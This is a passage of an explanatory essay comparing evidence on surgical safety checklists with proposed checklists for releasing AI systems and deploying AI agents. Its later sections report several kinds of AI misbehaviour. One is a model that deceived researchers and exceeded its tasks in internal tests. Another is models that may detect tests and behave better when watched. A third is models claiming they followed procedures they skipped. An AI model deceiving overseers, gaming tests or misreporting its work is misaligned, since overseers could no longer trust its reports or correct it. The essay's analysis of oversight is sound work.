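In Haugen and colleagues' study, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Urbach and Dimick objected that the second figure leaves out operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist, but the fall was still 7.5 percentage points when every operation was counted. A more serious problem is that the hospitals' own doctors recorded the complications and knew whether their department was using the checklist, although the researchers had not told them which outcomes the study measured. The study also covered only five specialties, too few for chance to even out the differences between them. Orthopaedics supplied 33% of the operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it. The effect on complications remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

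Deaths in the Norwegian trial fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the formula above, confirming a fall of that size would take about 5,600 operations in each group, and the trial's two groups had 2,212 and 3,083. Its planners had assumed a death rate of 8%. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence about complications but almost none about deaths.

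Hospitals in Michigan also tried a surgical programme, Keystone Surgery, which combined a checklist with the safety-culture programme from the state's intensive care project. Reames, Krell and Campbell (2015), in *A checklist-based intervention to improve surgical outcomes in Michigan*, compared participating hospitals with others and found no difference in wound infections or deaths within 30 days. This counts against the view that checklists work once hospitals also attend to culture. One possible reason for the result is that many participating hospitals could not collect their results and report them regularly to staff, whereas the intensive care units had received their infection counts every month.

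South Carolina's result was much better. Hospitals there followed a twelve-step programme in which they adapted the checklist, tried it on a small scale, and observed and coached the teams using it. The state's hospital association invited every hospital, and 14 completed the programme. In those 14, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the other 44 it rose from 3.5% to 3.71%. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* reports this as a 22% reduction, but the death rate in the 14 hospitals fell by 16%. The rest of the 22% comes mainly from the rise at the other hospitals.

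The comparison is also biased because the hospitals sorted themselves into the two groups. A hospital that can finish a twelve-step programme is probably well run in other ways. Urbach and Dimick noted that deaths did not fall statewide. In the same debate, Haynes and Gawande accepted that the hospitals in such studies may have been ready to improve already, but replied that even motivated teams need a tool.

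Scotland's national safety programme began introducing the checklist in 2008, with a local champion in every hospital and years of monitoring and support. A 2019 study by Ramsay, Haynes and others found that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during the programme, with no such fall among patients admitted without an operation, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. The comparison doesn't isolate the checklist's effect, because the programme had other parts and surgery could have become safer for other reasons.

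The successful programmes in South Carolina and Scotland gave hospitals long-term practical support, and Ontario's did not. That fits Gawande's account, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that keen, well-run hospitals improve with or without a checklist. Michigan fits neither neatly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to randomise many hospitals to get the checklist with support, support alone, or neither, and none of these studies did that.

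### What the reviews conclude

Most reviews that pool the studies support the checklist. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of earlier studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in their results "critically low" on a standard quality scale. Most of the underlying studies had no random assignment, and pooling them does not remove a bias they share.

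Newer reviews draw on much the same evidence. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, also from 2024, covers 13 before-and-after, cohort or longitudinal studies. Mascagni and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the checklist is beneficial overall, but that the benefit varies with how well hospitals introduce it. They rely on reviews from 2011 and 2014.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, an older review of 25 studies, includes evidence that good implementation does not always improve outcomes. One US programme trained, monitored and coached its surgical teams, but its death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Infections halved after bowel surgery but did not change significantly after most other kinds of surgery.

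The evidence that the checklist prevents complications is stronger than the evidence that it prevents deaths. A modest fall in deaths is quite possible where teams actually use it. A halving is hard to believe in a modern hospital, since Urbach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Many of the steps were also standard practice in North America long before 2008. Judging by the antibiotic figures from the eight-city study, poorer hospitals may have had more to gain. Even Urbach and Dimick want surgeons to keep using the checklist, because they think it improves teamwork and gives nurses a bigger role in the operation.

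## How have hospital methods been used in AI deployment, and where does the comparison fail?

Several groups have proposed checklists to complete before releasing an AI system. Most took the idea from aviation or general risk management. A smaller body of work uses hospital evidence directly, mainly evidence on incident reporting and on how long it takes to change a workplace culture.

### Checklists from aviation and risk management

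In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed that companies audit their own AI systems before launch, in five stages that run from defining the product's purpose to a final review of its risks. They illustrated the process with two invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the auditors might ask it to train the system on a wider range of faces. The other wanted a tool to screen families for child abuse, and the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

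Raji and colleagues take the checklists in their audit from aerospace. They warn that engineers may fill in the checklists blindly, and they advise against yes/no questions because people can answer those by ticking a box. They draw their medical lessons mostly from the makers of devices such as infusion pumps, whom US law requires to document each stage of a design. They come closest to hospital safety work when they cite safety audits in intensive care to support interviewing a product's engineers.

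Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommended checklists to companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. They started from IEC 31010, an international risk-management standard, and reviewed ten techniques used in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They gave checklists the mildest of their three grades, "encouraged". They thought checklists would suit frequent decisions whose risks add up, such as whether to publish a piece of research, and that certain answers on a checklist could send the decision to management. They expected some staff to fill in the lists superficially and noted that a fixed list tends to miss risks nobody has thought of.

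These lists serve a different purpose from the surgical one. A surgical team uses its checklist mostly to confirm steps that everyone already knows, such as counting the sponges. Koessler and Schuett's checklist is a questionnaire for judging how risky a decision is, and they deliberately left out techniques that help people perform routine tasks reliably. Results from operating rooms are therefore little evidence of whether such a questionnaire would work.

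### Hospital evidence on reporting and culture

Incident reporting has a closer link to hospitals. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries, including healthcare. In one hospital study it cites, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm, so a system that accepts only reports of serious injuries loses most of the available lessons. In an emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, relatives and risk managers added others. Wei and Heim want AI users and outsiders to be able to report too, because no company sees everything that happens to its product.

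Wei and Heim would usually separate reporting for learning from reporting for accountability, as *To Err Is Human* recommended, since people who fear a fine are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes. The standard model of reporting for learning comes from American aviation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected more than two million reports since 1975 and removes the reporters' identities. The railways copied the scheme, but only 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as willing as airlines to take part, because AI companies compete hard and guard technical details.

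The National Academy of Medicine, the Institute of Medicine's successor, is interested in what AI can do for hospitals rather than what hospital methods can do for AI. A commentary it published in July 2026 calls overall patient harm "resistant to change" and proposes automated, standardised measurement of safety across the US health system, with open reporting of the results. Those measurements could settle some of the disputes over whether hospitals have become safer, but the commentary does not propose a system for reporting AI incidents.

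Some people in AI safety have used hospitals to estimate how long a company would need to become reliable. Their example is Genesis Health System, a group serving five hospitals in Iowa, which published a graph showing that its rate of serious safety events fell over about eight years of changes to management and culture. They argue that hospitals have an easier task than AI companies because hospital failures are visible and everyone on the staff wants to avoid killing patients. In 2023, when this argument appeared, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030. A company that started then and needed eight years would finish in 2031, after the date in his forecast.

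The evidence for the eight-year figure is thin, and the people who made the argument had doubts about it. Genesis was reporting its own success and was vague about what counted as a serious safety event. The Michigan intensive care units cut infections by about two-thirds within 18 months, which suggests that hospitals can reduce one well-understood harm much faster than they can change a whole organisation. It's still reasonable to conclude that a company can't build a safety culture in the month before a launch.

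### A checklist for deploying AI agents

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, August 2026) contains one of the more concrete recent lists. It is for organisations that want to hand part of their work to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. One example is a bank that has an agent approve loans. The list centres on the agent's trajectory, which records its reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. The paper cites no hospital research, but its list is specific enough to compare with the ones hospitals used.

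| Phase | The ten questions, shortened |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Do you record trajectories? Do you know the likely failures in your field? Have you defined acceptance criteria? Have you run a full test in a realistic copy of the workplace? Have you set up human oversight and rollback (a way to undo a faulty deployment)? |
| Early deployment | Do you monitor trajectories? Can users report failures? Do you intervene when a task is failing? |
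| Sustained deployment | Do you turn lessons from past trajectories into reusable knowledge? Have you measured and reported how thorough your testing was? |

The first five questions have a natural pause point just before launch, but Huo and colleagues don't specify when work must stop or who has to be present. The other five concern continuing activities such as monitoring, which a busy team could put off for months.

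The list is short enough, with five questions in its largest group, at the low end of Gawande's range of five to nine. But each question covers a whole project, and a yes can mean very little. If the bank's agent failed its full test and missed every acceptance criterion, the bank could still truthfully answer yes to the questions about criteria and testing, because they cover only whether it defined the criteria and ran the test. All ten questions are also yes/no, a format Raji and colleagues had advised against.

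Huo and colleagues give a reason and a method for each item, but no evidence that any of them has reduced harm from agents in use. Recording trajectories hardly needs a trial to justify it, since nobody can investigate a failure without a record of it. Two other items are weaker by the researchers' own account. The last item requires a measure of how thorough the testing was, but they list a rigorous measure of this among the field's unsolved problems. The ninth has agents learn from their own past work, but they warn that learned skills can be wrong and that an agent can drift away from what the organisation intended.

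The biggest gap is the authority to stop the agent. In Michigan, a nurse could stop the doctor first and argue about it afterwards. Under the oversight question, the bank would sort the agent's decisions into those a person reviews beforehand, those a person reviews afterwards and those the agent makes alone, but no named person would have the right to halt the agent or order a rollback. When a task fails, Huo and colleagues advise trying to correct the agent "before rolling back or escalating". That makes sense if the agent has misread a form, but it is a poor default if the agent has begun approving loans without authorisation.

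The list also lacks a measured outcome. Reports from users come closest, but users report only what they notice, and an applicant whom the agent wrongly refused may never find out. The suggested statistics, such as the variety of trajectories tested, describe the tests rather than the harm. Michigan's units counted infections every month, so they could see whether their effort was working.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2025), deals more with what an agent should be able to do: whether the setting is high-stakes, whether the agent needs each tool, and whether its permissions are the minimum for the task. These checks limit the damage a faulty agent could do, while most of Huo and colleagues' questions help a team find the fault.

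### Whether the checks prevent harm

Pronovost could choose five steps that already had good evidence behind them. Few AI checks have been shown to prevent harm in use, so a company that follows even a much better list perfectly may still be carrying out the wrong steps.

One answer is that developers can't wait for trials, and that a check can be worth having if it sometimes stops a bad release, as happened at OpenAI. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI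 had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, so the company gave up something valuable.

The case shows that a pre-release check can stop a leading company from releasing a model, despite commercial pressure. It doesn't show that the check prevented harm, because nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done after release or whether later safeguards would have caught any harmful behaviour. It also isn't evidence for checklists in particular, since the decision may have depended on the judgement of a few senior people.

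Nurses at Johns Hopkins often used their authority to stop a procedure, but the hospital still had to count infections to learn whether patients were better off. Counting shelved models likewise doesn't show whether people are better off, and it leaves out any dangerous model that passed the tests.

### Harms too rare to count

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure in one deployment out of 1,000, and a new check halves that rate. With the sample-size formula used above for surgical deaths, the number of deployments needed in each group is:

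n = 7.84 × [(0.001 × 0.999) + (0.0005 × 0.9995)] ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 47,000

If the failure happens once in 100,000 deployments, the number rises to about 4.7 million. A catastrophe that has never happened can't be studied this way.

AI developers have an advantage over surgeons here if a deployment means one task given to an agent. A large company could reach 47,000 tasks quickly and randomly choose which ones get the extra check. Software can also switch a check off for the next task, which a surgical team can't do. But if a deployment means the release of a new model, no company will have 47,000 of them. Many release checks apply to a new model as a whole, so having many users doesn't help much.

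The tasks are also not independent. A flaw in the model can affect all of them at once, so 47,000 tasks done by one model are more like 47,000 operations by one surgeon than operations in many hospitals. The number needed could therefore be much higher.

Measuring near misses could partly solve this problem. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that ratio held for the failure that happens once in 100,000 deployments, about 0.3% of deployments would have a near miss, and a trial could detect a halving of that rate with roughly 16,000 deployments per group instead of 4.7 million. But the smaller trial would show whether a check reduces harm only if near misses and harm have the same causes. A check that stops an agent from making small mistakes with forms might not stop it from sending a customer's money to the wrong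 account on rare occasions.

### Tests that a model recognises

Unlike bacteria in a hospital, an AI model might behave better when it is being watched. During safety tests, some models have generated text saying that they are probably being tested. This doesn't show that they behave differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in such a test weaker evidence of how the model will behave with real users.

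Hospital staff can behave differently when they know they are being watched, just as AI models can when they detect a test. This is why nurses at Johns Hopkins at first observed doctors secretly. AI developers can similarly make tests look like ordinary work, and they can keep checking a system after release, when the users are real. Disguising tests gets harder as models get better at spotting them. Checking after release is more dependable, but it finds a problem only after the system has reached the public.

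### Steps reported but not performed

An AI system may also report that it has followed a procedure when it has not. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested six models, all since superseded, on instructions such as opening 50 files one at a time. When the prompt gave the instruction no further emphasis, the models followed it in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times but never followed it. Shin compares this with audits of surgical checklists, citing a gap of 96.5 percentage points between what staff said and what they did.

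The result depends heavily on the wording and the task. When the prompt also told the models not to read the files as a batch, four of the six complied at least 90% of the time. In other experiments, the models recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time when told to, but hid personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. Shin argues that this difference arises because training rewards text that people like, such as stated reasons, but doesn't reward doing the steps in the right order. This explanation fits the results, though the experiments did not directly test the effect of training.

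This failure is easier to catch in software than in surgery. Researchers have to stand in the operating room to find out whether surgeons really use their checklist, but a computer can log every action an agent takes. Shin used such logs to identify the skipped steps. Nine people who read only the models' text did far worse, and as a group they failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. The problem may also be simple to fix once someone knows about it, since a single correction worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the ordinary prompt.

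Logs record that an agent opened a file, but not whether it took the contents into account. And if a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, Huo and colleagues' monitors will learn less from the trajectory about why it acted as it did.

### Settings nobody foresaw

A surgical checklist works partly because everyone agrees what should happen in an operation. High-reliability engineering, which is used for bridges and spacecraft instruments, goes much further. Engineers state exactly what a part must do in every situation that matters, work out why it will do so, and check their test results against that explanation. For instance, a sensor might have to give a reading every few milliseconds within a stated margin of error.

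Critics of applying these methods to advanced AI imagine a system that founds and runs a company by itself. Nobody could specify its daily actions in advance, because its value would lie in finding opportunities that nobody had noticed. It would also act in conditions that no safe test could reproduce, and some of its mistakes might be permanent. The critics still consider these methods the minimum for a technology that has to work the first time. But they suspect that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and they think nobody yet knows how to write or test such a specification.

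Even if developers specified only what an AI must not do, starting with breaking the law, engineers would need to understand the system well enough to predict that it would obey those rules in a new setting, which is harder than writing them. Gradual release helps because developers can learn from small failures before risking larger ones. It helps less if the last stage is very different from the earlier ones, because a system that passed every earlier test may still fail under the new conditions.

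A better reply is to narrow the setting. The bank can't predict every decision its loan agent will make, but it can cap the size of the loans, restrict the agent to one database and let an employee switch it off. Engineers know how to specify and test such limits, and Stix and colleagues recommend restricting tools and permissions for much the same reason. This would work well for the loan agent but would be harder to apply to an AI that runs a company, because each restriction removes some of the owner's reason for using it.
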